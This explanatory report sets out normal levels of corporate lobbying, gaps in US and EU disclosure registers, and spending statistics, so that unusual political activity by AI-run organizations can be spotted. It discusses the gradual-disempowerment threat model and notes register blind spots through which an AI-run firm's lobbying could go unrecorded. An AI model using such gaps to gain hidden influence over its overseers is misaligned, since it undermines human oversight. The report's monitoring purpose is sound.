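# Normal levels and returns of corporate lobbying, and how to tell when an AI-run organization's political activity is unusual

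## What corporate lobbying is and why a baseline is needed

Lobbying is paid work to influence legislators or government officials on a law, a regulation or a public contract. Companies lobby in every large democracy, and so do trade unions, charities, universities and city governments. It is legal, and in the United States the First Amendment protects it as part of the right to petition the government. For big companies it is a routine expense, like legal fees, though the amounts vary hugely and most small firms spend nothing.

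That variation makes it hard to tell whether any one organization's political activity is unusual. The problem is more pressing now that AI systems may come to make most of the decisions in some organizations. Such an organization might gain influence over the agencies and legislatures that oversee it, and it could do so lawfully by lobbying. To notice this, an observer needs a baseline, meaning the range of political activity expected from an ordinary organization of a given kind at a given time. Nearly all the evidence for such a baseline comes from human-run companies, most of them American.

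### How companies lobby

VoxEU's *The dynamics of firm lobbying* summarizes the fairly exact definitions in the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. A "lobbying contact" is any spoken or written communication, including email, with a covered official in Congress or the executive branch. "Lobbying activities" include these contacts and the work behind them, such as planning, research and coordination with other lobbyists. A lobbyist is an individual who works for a client for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact, and devotes at least a fifth of that work to lobbying over a three-month period. Because the Act defines lobbyists as individuals, it is unclear how it would treat an AI system that writes to a congressional office on a company's behalf.

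A company can lobby officials through its own staff, an outside lobbying firm or a trade association. Large companies use all three at once. *Generative Influence*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts who lobbied on AI in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, ahead of Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. The Chamber represents businesses in general. Its members pay dues and it lobbies in its own name, so a company's position can reach Congress without the company's name on it. Narrower associations can grow quickly when their subject becomes contentious. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

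Much of the work consists of meetings. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes one at the White House on December 10, 2025, where the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman met with President Trump, the commerce secretary and technology executives, and the visitors pressed for more exports of AI chips and tools. A more typical meeting involves a legislator's aide and goes unreported. Lobbyists also send proposed wording for a bill or an amendment, which the legislator's staff can adopt, change or ignore. To influence regulations, companies usually submit written comments. Before a US agency issues a rule, it normally publishes a proposal and invites anyone to respond, and companies' technical and legal submissions can run to hundreds of pages.

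Some of the services companies buy from lobbyists involve little persuasion. An article on the website of Mehlman Consulting, a lobbying firm, describes clients who mainly want to know what the federal government is about to do, and others who want to be introduced to the officials who buy its AI tools.

### Campaign donations and bribery

The simplest way to distinguish lobbying from campaign donations and bribery is by who receives the money. A company that lobbies pays the lobbyist. A donor gives to a candidate's campaign, or to a group that campaigns for or against candidates. A briber gives an official something of value in return for an official act, and that is a crime whatever the merits of the act.

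The rules for lobbying and for donations have separate histories. The Tillman Act of 1907 barred American companies from giving directly to candidates, as the VoxEU column notes. Companies can instead set up political action committees, which must raise their money from voluntary donations by individuals. The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* also opened the way for corporations to give unlimited amounts to outside groups that campaign independently, such as super PACs.

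That route can carry far more money than lobbying does. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter election-finance rules, puts donations made this way by AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts federal lobbying by three of the leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, at about $37 million in total from the beginning of 2024 to September 2026. The two totals cover different spenders and periods, so the comparison is only rough. Still, an observer who watched lobbying alone would miss a good deal of the industry's political spending. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) similarly suggests that super PACs and gifts to the president's projects may matter more than traditional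 lobbying under the Trump administration.

### What an AI-run organization is

An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI systems make most operating and strategic decisions, while humans act as owners, directors or outside overseers. OpenAI and Nvidia do not fit this definition because human executives run them, although Sam Altman has said he wants OpenAI to become the first big company with an AI in charge. A company also does not fit if its lobbyists only use a chatbot to draft letters.

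The organizations that come closest to being AI-run today are tiny. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business an AI agent can manage. The agent, Luna, decides on stock, prices and daily operations and hires the staff (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy it had written (Stan 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

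As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of an AI-run business lobbying a government or donating to a campaign. The closest is an experiment by Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, who chose the cause and wrote an opinion article himself, then used an AI agent only to pitch it to the *Los Angeles Times* from a new email account. The newspaper published the article.

Legal scholars and officials are nonetheless preparing for larger cases. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an "A-corp", a legal entity whose decisions come from "an ever-shifting collection of AIs, rather than humans". The law would treat it as a single actor. A draft bill in Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, would create something close to this. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an AI agent would manage an "Artificial Intelligence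 Company" without routine human supervision. One person or entity would own the company, which could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. No legislator had introduced the bill by mid-November.

In the draft, a committee under the Secretary of State would admit companies to a trial program and could exempt them from particular state laws if the responsible agencies agreed. The committee would include four nonvoting legislators and would recommend changes in AI law to the legislature. An AI-run company in the program, or its owner, would therefore have ordinary commercial reasons to want the goodwill of the people supervising it. The AI manager would have to record every action it took, and the state could demand those records, but the public could not inspect them. Outside observers would have to rely on what the company disclosed elsewhere.

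Supporters argue that the same arrangement would improve accountability, because a legal identity would make an autonomous system's actions traceable and give injured parties someone to sue. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) sets out the public case for the plan. John Nay heads the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would chair the committee.

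### The argument about gradual disempowerment

A broader fear is that many small gains in influence could add up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. It says economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well today because people vote and choose what to buy, and also because these institutions cannot run without human work. As AI systems replace workers, managers and officials, that dependence would weaken, and votes and purchases would have less effect. AI systems may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. Losses in one institution would then spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people would use their money to shape policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy would bring them more money.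 The paper's precedent is the tobacco industry's decades of lobbying and advertising, which were carried out entirely by people. By the end of this process, people would no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, and might not even be able to secure their own subsistence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this story each change reinforces the next and society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Real societies argue, organize and fight over new technologies, and Jedlička expects such conflict to slow, divert or reverse the trend. The objection is slightly overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that the remedies can backfire. For example, a state that redistributes the wealth AI produces gains economic leverage over its citizens. But Jedlička is partly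 right, because they give reasons why resistance might fail without estimating how strong it would be. Delaware's plan has already met resistance. In October 2026, before any company of the new type existed, James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the state's governor to demand documents on safety assessments and industry involvement (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

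Neither side has shown that it is right about the long run, but the practical need is much the same either way, because people can only oppose influence they have noticed. Kulveit and colleagues call for measurements such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. A baseline for political activity would be a similar measurement.

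### Why "$5 million on lobbying" means little by itself

Suppose a company reports spending $5 million on lobbying last year. That would be 0.01% of sales for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $50 million, and most people would want the smaller company to explain it.

A company's industry might explain high lobbying spending. Coretsu, a start-up that offers AI tools to the government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in a single quarter, according to an article on Mehlman Consulting's site. That is a lot of money for a young company, but because its customer is the government, the spending is much like a sales budget.

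Timing matters just as much. OpenAI spent $380,000 in 2023, the year it began lobbying, and $1.8 million in the first half of 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). A report of $5 million would have been thirteen times the company's 2023 total. By the third quarter of 2026, POGO found, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia were spending a combined $7.5 million or so a quarter, nearly 60% more than a year before, while Congress was considering at least 99 bills on AI. At that rate, the three companies would each spend an average of $5 million in half a year. For Meta, $5 million would have been a large cut, since it spent $26.29 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

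### Three questions to keep apart

We can partly establish how much lobbying is normal by counting what companies publicly disclose. A baseline should show both how many companies lobby at all and how much those that do spend. If Andon Market hired a lobbyist tomorrow, that would be unusual and the amount would hardly matter, because few corner shops have one. There is also no population of AI-run companies to count, so any baseline has to use similar human-run companies, and someone has to decide what counts as similar.

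A baseline needs to cover returns as well as spending, because a company could spend a normal amount on lobbying and still gain unusually large tax cuts, lighter rules or government contracts. If an AI system were unusually good at persuasion, or at finding the right official to approach, this might show up only in the returns. Returns are much harder to measure than spending, because companies that lobby tend to be larger and better connected than those that do not, and some would have done well anyway. But without knowing what human-run companies gain from lobbying, we cannot tell whether an AI-run company's gains are suspicious.

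By itself, a departure from normal shows only that somebody should look further. Coretsu would stand out in almost any comparison of start-ups by size, for a reason that is simple to explain, and a watchdog that treated every such case as misconduct would mostly raise false alarms. Missing a real problem is harder to guard against. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, each company lobbies for its own profits much as companies do now, and the harm comes from their combined effect. If AI systems came to run most of an industry and its lobbying grew every year, a baseline set at the industry's current average would rise too, and no single company would stand out.

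## What public registers record and what they miss

Most information about the scale of lobbying comes from forms that lobbyists and their employers fill in themselves. The US federal register collects dollar amounts every quarter but almost nothing about who met whom. The EU's Transparency Register has less precise financial figures, but it links to published lists of meetings.

### Filing in the United States

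A US company has to register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act only if it employs a lobbyist and spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The Act defines a lobbyist as someone who makes at least two lobbying contacts and spends at least a fifth of their working time for the client on lobbying. A hired lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. These amounts took effect in January 2025 and are due to be adjusted for inflation again in 2029, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025).

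The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) includes many small examples. In one, an employee calls her local congressman in June at her supervisor's request. She spends a quarter of her time on the issue but expects to make no more calls, so her company does not have to register. In August her supervisor asks her to follow up and she makes a second contact, so the company has 45 days to register.

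The registration form lists the client and the lobbyists, along with any senior government posts the lobbyists held in the previous 20 years. It also lists outside organizations that contribute more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and help direct it. After registering, the company or firm files a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter, even if it did no lobbying.

Each quarterly report gives a single dollar total and lists the general subjects of the lobbying, such as tariffs or the environment, using standard codes. Under each code are the specific issues and bill numbers, the lobbyists who worked on them, and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. Because some bills contain hundreds of provisions, filers must also make clear which ones interested the client. But the form has no field for whether the client supported or opposed a bill, which members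 of Congress the lobbyists spoke to, or how often. Lobbyists and their employers also report certain political donations twice a year.

The dollar total is a "good faith estimate", and it covers more than lobbyists' pay. If the chief executive of a registered defense contractor flies to Washington to talk to a Pentagon official about renewing a contract, the company has to count the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary, even though the executive is not a lobbyist. It also has to count the time an assistant spent writing the talking points. Some companies ask their staff to track their hours, while others may report the whole budget of their Washington office, so two companies that do the same amount of lobbying can file quite different totals.

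Companies can also choose which definition of lobbying to use. Under the ordinary one, known as Method A, they report only federal lobbying and leave out the cost of advertisements that urge voters to contact their representatives. Under the tax code's definition, they must include state lobbying and such appeals to the public, but it covers fewer executive branch officials. A company that chooses the tax definition must use it for a full calendar year. If it changes methods in January, its reported spending can jump even if its activities haven't changed. Observers can check for this because a box on the report shows the method used.

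### How accurate the US reports are

Each year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, asks a random sample of filers for evidence of what they reported. Its latest audit, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), covered 101 of the 71,497 quarterly reports from the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025 that had at least $5,000 of activity.

The dollar amounts were the best-documented entries in the lobbying reports. GAO estimates that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports, and that the documents differed from the reported amount by $10,000 or more in only about 2% of those reports.

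| Entry in the quarterly report | Reports with documents for every relevant item |
|---|---|
| Income or expenses | 94% |
| Subject codes | 87% |
| Contact with the Senate | 84% of reports that listed it |
| Contact with the House | 82% of reports that listed it |
| Federal agencies contacted | 81% of reports that listed any |
| Individual lobbyists | 80% |

Because the sample is small, the margins of error reach 10 percentage points, and 14 for the agencies. The law does not require lobbyists to keep supporting documents, so an entry without them is not necessarily false. Some of GAO's other findings are clearer signs of error. About 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job, and filers amended nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them. GAO also compared 160 donation reports with election records and estimated that 7% of all such reports left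 out at least one donation.

Comparisons between years should use the revised figures in the same audit. GAO found that it had understated compliance on some entries from 2016 to 2024, by as much as 11 points, because it had counted items that the lobbyists said were not relevant to the quarter.

The money figures are reasonably reliable for the companies that file. GAO's audit is much less informative about everyone else, because it starts from reports that already exist. Congress did not ask GAO to look for people who should have registered but didn't, or to check whether filers reported all their lobbying.

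Enforcement consists mostly of reminders. A violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $200,000 or, in a criminal case, up to five years in prison. For the years 2016 to 2025, congressional officials sent the US attorney's office in Washington 12,391 referrals for failure to file. By December 2025, the lobbyists had filed in about 46% of those cases. Many of the remaining cases involve people who have left their firms. The office had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals on this work in early 2026, and its officials reported no civil or criminal actions against lobbyists in 2025.

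### The European Union's register

The EU register covers lobbying of the European Parliament, the European Commission and, since 2021, the Council, where national governments negotiate. It is based on an agreement between the three institutions, not on a law, so they cannot fine anyone for failing to register. Their main way to encourage registration is to limit access. Lobbyists must register to get a long-term pass to the Parliament or to speak at a committee hearing there, and senior Commission officials are supposed to meet only registered lobbyists. The agreement applies to any person, company or group that lobbies, with no equivalent of the American test of whether an individual employee spends enough time lobbying.

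Applicants describe their aims, the EU proposals they want to influence, their memberships and the number of people who work on lobbying. Companies that represent themselves also estimate their yearly lobbying costs by choosing a band, such as €100,000 to €199,999. A company at the bottom of that band could nearly double its spending without changing its entry. Lobbying firms list their clients and what each one pays. Organizations that do not represent commercial interests give their total budget and main sources of funding instead of a lobbying cost. Registrants must update all of this once a year.

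Totals built from these entries are therefore minimums. The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* reports a total of "at least" €381.75 million. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compiled it from declarations by companies and trade associations, excluding those that declared less than €1 million.

In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, published a review of the register covering 2019 to 2022. It tested all 12,653 entries and looked more closely at 100 that seemed risky, for instance because staff numbers and costs did not match. It found duplicate registrations, missing mandatory data, and incomplete or inconsistent financial figures. Because the auditors chose the 100 entries for their warning signs, the results do not give an error rate comparable to GAO's.

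According to the review, the register's staff checked about a third of registrants a year, and between 2019 and 2021 they removed 24% of those they checked, either as ineligible or for failing to update their data. The figure fell to 14% in 2022, after staff began to vet new applicants before listing them. Registrants choose their own category, which determines what they must disclose. Of 3,529 registrants that called themselves NGOs or similar networks, 1,207 said they represented only their own or their members' interests, and so did not have to disclose their funding.

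In one case in the review, a lobbyist missed the annual update, dropped off the register in May 2020 and registered again the next month under a new number. Everything it had filed before May then disappeared from the public website, which left observers no record of its past activity to use as a baseline.

The published meetings are more useful because observers can use them to measure access directly. Commissioners and the Commission's directors-general must publish their meetings with lobbyists, which appear on the register's site. In January 2025 the Commission extended its meeting rules to all its managers. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026) cites an analysis by the news service Table.Media, which found that individual companies had 40% of the meetings with commissioners' offices in 2025, trade associations 29% and NGOs 16%.

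Members of the European Parliament have had to publish their scheduled meetings since November 2023, but the entries are hard to use. The Good Lobby's *Who is the new EU Parliament meeting* criticizes descriptions such as "exchange of views" and says that members often fail to link a meeting correctly to the lobbyist's entry in the register. The auditors pointed out that the institutions' definitions of a meeting excluded chance meetings, emails and unscheduled phone calls.

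The auditors had criticized the secretariat of the EU Transparency Register for having no rules of procedure, and the register now has them. In November 2025, a working group from the three institutions published recommendations for a wider revision.

### Lobbying that the registers miss

The time test leaves out a good deal of paid political work in the United States. The Clerk's guidance describes a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One talks to officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying. The other spends 25% of his time for the client on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays. A former senator who plans a campaign and lets other people make the calls would not count as a lobbyist either.

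An AI-run organization might lobby without appearing in the register, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act counts only individuals as lobbyists and the work might cost too little to reach the threshold of $16,000 a quarter. An empty record therefore doesn't prove that such an organization has stayed out of politics.

Registers also obscure lobbying that companies fund through trade associations. A registered company must ask each of its associations what share of its dues pays for lobbying and add that amount to its own total, but the total does not show how much went to which association. A company with no lobbyists of its own does not register and reports nothing. An association has to name a member only if the member contributes more than $5,000 a quarter and actively participates in directing the lobbying. In one of the guidance's examples, a member pays $30,000 a month ($360,000 a year)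 toward an association's lobbying and gives it a list of legislative priorities. The association does not have to name the member, because sending a list does not count as active participation.

Federal reports also omit much state and local lobbying. A company that uses the ordinary federal method reports none of it, so an observer has to check each state's records. This would matter for a company created under Delaware's proposed program, because its most important regulators would be state officials.

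Rounding can seriously distort the reported spending of small companies but matters little for big ones. Filers report amounts under $5,000 only as "less than $5,000" and round larger amounts to the nearest $10,000. A lobbying firm that earns $6,000 from a client every quarter reports $40,000 for the year instead of $24,000. For a company that spends millions, the error on its own reports is at most $20,000 a year. Coretsu, the start-up with five lobbying firms, falls in between, as rounding could shift its $610,000 quarter by up to $25,000, or about 4%.

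Researchers must match filings to companies before using them in a baseline, and the client names can make this difficult. In GAO's sample, one client appears as "Chubb INA Holdings, Inc. (formerly ACE INA Holdings, Inc.)". Another appears as "Bockorny Group, Inc. on behalf of Medgene Labs", where Bockorny Group is an intermediary and Medgene Labs is the company with the interest. Subsidiaries add to the difficulty because each normally applies the $16,000 test to its own spending. Five subsidiaries that each spent $15,000 a quarter could spend $300,000 a year in total without registering, unless the parent company actually controlled the lobbyists.

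Even for very large companies, a missing lobbying report can be hard to interpret. In *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) searched for lobbying reports from 836 companies that had been in the S&P 500 at some point since 2008, and found at least one report for 651 of them. The other 185 may never have lobbied, may have lobbied only through associations, or may have filed under names that the search missed.

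The US reports also do not divide spending by subject. A company that spends $500,000 in a quarter and lists taxes, trade and AI could have spent nearly all of it on any one of them. POGO's $37 million figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia covers everything those companies lobbied on, including subjects that have little to do with AI. Researchers can count the reports or lobbyists that mention a subject, which is how Bloomberg Government showed that filings on trade rose in 2025. But a single phone call about tariffs can add one filing to a quarter's count, the same as a year-long campaign can.

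### Two totals for 2025

These problems affect even the national total. Trackers using the same 2025 filings have put it at about $5.0 billion and about $5.3 billion. The higher figure is Bloomberg Government's. The lower one matches the pace recorded by the Center for Responsive Politics, a research group that compiles the filings. According to the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying*, the group counted $3.77 billion for the first three quarters, or roughly $5.0 billion over a full year at the same rate. A busy fourth quarter could narrow the gap, but closing it would have required spending 22% above the average of the first three quarters.

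The trackers also have to decide how to handle double counting. Suppose a company pays $100,000 in dues toward an association's lobbying, and the association spends the money on an outside firm. If the company and the association both have lobbyists on staff, the same $100,000 appears in the company's report, the association's report and the outside firm's report, so adding up the filings would count it as $300,000. A tracker can leave out the outside firm's income when the client files its own report, but the dues are still counted twice, and the filings do not show how much to subtract. Totals can also depend on when a tracker downloads the data, because some reports are filed late or amended.

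A 6% disagreement is too small to cast doubt on the broad picture. Either figure would make 2025 a record before inflation, although the Examiner calculates that spending was about level with 2009 after inflation. The disagreement matters only for finer comparisons. If an observer took one company's spending from one tracker and its competitors' from another, a difference of a few percent could come from how the trackers count spending.

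### What an observer can measure

The registers are most useful for large companies that lobby openly and use the same reporting method every year. The ratings below assume the observer has already matched each company's names and subsidiaries.

| Quantity | US federal register | EU register |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large company lobbied directly | Well, by quarter | Fairly well, by year |
| How much a large company spent | Well, if the reporting method stays the same | Poorly, because of the bands |
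| How much a small company spent | Poorly, because of rounding and thresholds | Poorly |
| Which subjects and proposals it lobbied on | Well | Fairly well |
| How much it spent on each subject | Not at all | Not at all |
| Meetings with officials | Not at all | Fairly well for senior Commission officials, poorly for others |
| Lobbying through trade associations | Poorly | Poorly |
| Work by advisers who do not register | Not at all | Not at all |

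## Spending statistics: a few large firms do most of the lobbying

Researchers estimate what share of companies lobby at all by matching lobbying filings to companies. Published estimates for American companies range from 10% to 78%, mostly because the studies covered different companies and periods.

The lowest figure comes from *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013), which followed 3,260 companies that were on the US stock market throughout 1998 to 2006. About 6% lobbied in a typical year, and 10% lobbied at least once. *Power Law Lobbying* (Lincoln, 2020) studied 1,711 companies that stayed on the market from 1998 to 2015, and 23.6% of them lobbied in a typical year. Companies that last that long tend to be big, and these averaged $4.5 billion in annual sales, against $1.8 billion in the earlier sample. The highest figure, 78%, comes from the study by Conway and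 colleagues of past and present members of the S&P 500, an index of large companies.

| Companies counted | Period | Lobbied in a typical year | Lobbied at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,260 public companies (Kerr and colleagues) | 1998–2006 | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| 1,711 long-lived public companies (Lincoln) | 1998–2015 | 23.6% | 45.4% |
| 836 past and present S&P 500 members (Conway and colleagues) | 2008–2025 | not reported | 78% |

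Lincoln gives two conflicting counts of the companies that lobbied at least once. The count in the text is 935 of 1,711, or 54.6%, while the 45.4% in the table corresponds to 776 companies. The table's sales figures support the lower count. Companies that lobbied averaged $8,697 million in sales and the rest averaged $1,045 million, which matches the overall average of $4,516 million only if about 45% of the companies lobbied. The asset figures give the same answer, so 935 is almost certainly the number that never lobbied.

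The 10% figure is probably too low, even for the companies and years it covers. Based on the averages Kerr and colleagues report, their 3,260 companies spent about $860 million on lobbying over nine years, in 1998 dollars. Lincoln's smaller group spent $340 million in 1999 alone, in the same dollars. General Electric and Lockheed Martin were among the ten biggest spenders in Lincoln's group every year from 1998 to 2006, but neither is in Kerr and colleagues' top ten, which Microsoft leads with $58 million. Kerr and colleagues' sample must have left out some large spenders or failed to connect them with their filings. For Lincoln's study, a research assistant checked the software's matches by hand and added ones it had missed, such as "IBM" and "International Business Machines Corporation".

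### Companies that start lobbying rarely stop

Kerr and colleagues found that a company that lobbied one year had a 92% chance of lobbying the next. The rate was above 80% in every main industry and above 88% in every size group. Their figures imply that only about 1% of companies that did not lobby one year did so the next. As a result, companies that had lobbied the year before accounted for 96% of spending in a typical year. Lincoln found that 69% of the spending in 2015 came from companies that were already lobbying in 1998.

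It is unusual for a new company to appear in the lobbying register, but companies that already lobby often change the issues they lobby on. About 60% of those that lobbied in two consecutive years changed the list of issues they reported, so a new issue in a company's filings is ordinary.

Kerr and colleagues explain this by the cost of getting started. A firm new to lobbying has to find lobbyists, teach them about its business, learn the legal rules and work out which officials, allies and opponents matter. If it stops lobbying, it may have to repeat some of this work to return. Experience and contacts may also make lobbying more productive over time.

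In their model, a company that lobbied last year does so again if

π + δ(V₁ − V₀) ≥ 0

Here π is the extra profit that lobbying would bring this year. V₁ and V₀ are the company's expected future gains if it does and does not lobby now, and δ discounts them to today's value. A company that did not lobby last year faces a harder test:

π + δ(V₁ − V₀) ≥ F

where F is the cost of entry. Suppose that F is $100,000 and that keeping a lobbying operation going is worth $30,000 in future savings. A company that already lobbies will continue even if it expects to lose $20,000 on lobbying this year. A newcomer will stay out unless it expects to gain at least $70,000. If entry cost nothing and experience brought no benefit, last year's choice would make no difference.

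Persistence alone does not prove that entry costs matter, since a defense contractor has reasons to lobby every year even if starting costs little. The economists therefore ran regressions that controlled for sales, employment, research spending, import competition and lasting differences between companies. Having lobbied the year before still raised the chance of lobbying by 44 to 88 percentage points, depending on the method. The method behind the lowest estimate is known to understate such effects when the data cover only a few years, but the highest estimates are hard to believe because they leave almost nothing for lasting differences between companies to explain. The regressions also do not fully separate entry costs from the benefits of experience, and the economists could not estimate the entry cost in dollars.

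A change in visa rules provided a more direct test. In 2004 the yearly limit on new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreign workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000 because earlier laws expired. Congress had set the expiration date years before, so lobbying at the time could not have caused the cut. Kerr and colleagues used visa applications to measure how much each of 171 companies with many patents depended on the program. If starting to lobby were cheap, the companies that needed the visas most should have lobbied for more of them, whether or not they had lobbied before.

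The share of these companies lobbying on skilled immigration doubled from 6% in 2003 to 12% in 2004, but every company lobbying on it had already lobbied on some issue the year before. The gap between companies with and without lobbying experience was widest among the fifth that applied for the most visas. Of those that had lobbied on any subject in 2001–2003, 28% lobbied on skilled immigration in that period and 48% in 2004–2006. None of those without recent lobbying experience took up the issue. In the full sample of 3,260 companies, the only newcomer to do so was Nike, which had started lobbying on other subjects a year earlier.

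This is good evidence that companies that don't already lobby tend not to start even when the stakes rise, but it is weaker evidence about why. Most of the 171 companies already lobbied, so there were few non-lobbying companies that depended heavily on the visas. Some non-lobbying companies may also have relied on groups such as Compete America and TechNet, which formed around the issue.

Companies new to lobbying usually start small. Their median spending in the first year was $74,000, compared with $164,000 for all companies that lobbied, according to Kerr and colleagues. Those that kept lobbying increased their spending to about $200,000 and then leveled off (all amounts in 1998 dollars). OpenAI spent $380,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, which was nearly three times the typical starting amount after adjusting for inflation, and its spending kept rising. The comparison is rough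 because the earlier newcomers were all public companies and OpenAI is private. It may also become less useful if AI systems make it easier to learn the rules and find the right officials, since more companies could then start lobbying.

### How uneven the spending is

Lincoln found that companies that lobbied spent a median of $397,290 a year and a mean of $1,915,630. The mean is nearly five times the median because a few companies spend so much. General Electric spent $578 million over the 18 years, more than ten times what each of over 100 other companies in the top 150 spent. The paper's tables imply that the ten biggest spenders accounted for about a quarter of the whole group's lobbying spending. In Kerr and colleagues' sample, the top ten accounted for 35%.

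Lobbying spending is similarly uneven in the EU. Lincoln cites a study of companies in the EU's register, which spent an average of €265,000, although 70% spent less than €100,000. Spending is also concentrated within single industries. In energy, for example, the top tenth of companies and associations did about three-quarters of the spending.

### Does lobbying follow a power law?

Lincoln argues that these amounts follow a power law, a pattern also reported for city sizes. In a power law, the number of companies that spend at least x dollars is proportional to x⁻ᵇ, usually above some minimum amount. Doubling x then cuts that number by the same percentage, whether x goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $10 million to $20 million. When b is small, the number falls slowly, so very large spenders are more common.

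To estimate b, Lincoln ranked the companies by spending, with the largest first, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

ln(rank) = a − b × ln(spending)

A company's rank is the number of companies that spend at least as much as it does, so a power law would appear as a straight line with a slope of −b. The estimated slope was −0.36, so the number of companies spending at least a given amount would fall by about 22% each time that amount doubled. The line accounted for 82% of the variation, and the fit hardly changed from year to year.

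A slope that shallow does not fit the biggest spenders, because it implies that the top company spends about 560 times as much as the tenth. Altria, the tobacco company in tenth place, averaged about $13 million a year. General Electric, in first place, would therefore have had to spend about $7.5 billion a year, but it averaged $32 million.

Lincoln also added a squared term, which allows the line to bend, and the fit rose from 82% to 97%. The bend is large, although the paper treats it as a slight deviation from a power law. The slope is about −0.20 at the median company's spending and about −0.56 at $10 million. In a true power law, doubling the amount would reduce the number of companies by the same percentage from any starting point. Here, doubling it from the median reduces the number by about 15%, and doubling it from $10 million reduces the number by about 34%.

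A slope that steepens steadily suggests something closer to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of spending form a bell curve. About 400 of the companies lobbied in a typical year. If their spending were lognormal, with the median and mean that Lincoln found, the tenth-largest spender would spend about $13 million, which matches Altria's average. The largest would spend more than $50 million, which is above General Electric's average but much closer to it than $7.5 billion is. This is only a rough check, because it compares a typical year with averages over 18 years.

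The good fit of the straight line is not strong evidence for a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values from each of three distributions, a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three looked roughly straight on a logarithmic plot. A lognormal can stay close to a straight line over a huge range of values, so a straight line often fits well even when the power law is wrong. In an example from *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, a straight line accounted for 96% of the variation in simulated data that did not follow a power law, compared with 82% of the variation in the lobbying data.

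Neighboring points on the plot are also not independent, because each company's rank counts all the companies above it. Clauset and colleagues warn that the usual formulas then make the slope look much more precise than it is.

They recommend a stricter procedure. The researcher first picks the minimum amount above which the data most closely match a power law, then estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the data above that minimum most probable. Next, the researcher simulates many datasets from the fitted power law and checks whether the real data lie unusually far from it. If the power law passes, a likelihood ratio test can compare it with a lognormal or another alternative. Lincoln did not report these tests. A power law could still describe the very largest spenders, but the published results do not establish one, and a lognormal fits them better.

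For ordinary amounts, an observer can count how many companies spent more without settling this debate. The choice of distribution matters when a company spends more than almost any has before. Suppose an AI-run company spent $100 million on lobbying in a year. If the straight line were right, 43% of the companies that spend at least $10 million would spend at least $100 million, so the AI-run company would be unremarkable. If the lognormal were right, fewer than 3% would spend that much.

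### Spending and company size

Big companies are much more likely to lobby. In the sample that Kerr and colleagues studied, companies that lobbied had nearly four times the sales of those that did not. Among companies that lobbied, however, size was only weakly related to spending. The correlation between sales and lobbying spending was 0.28, so differences in sales accounted for only about 8% of the variation in spending. The correlation with the number of employees was 0.19. Kerr and colleagues see this as another sign of entry costs, since size would help a company start lobbying but matter less afterward.

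Size makes a large difference to lobbying spending even among the largest companies. Lincoln cites a study of the S&P 500 in which the 100 largest companies spent $490 million on federal lobbying in 2015, while the other 400 spent $363 million. That is an average of $4.9 million per company in the first group and $0.9 million in the second.

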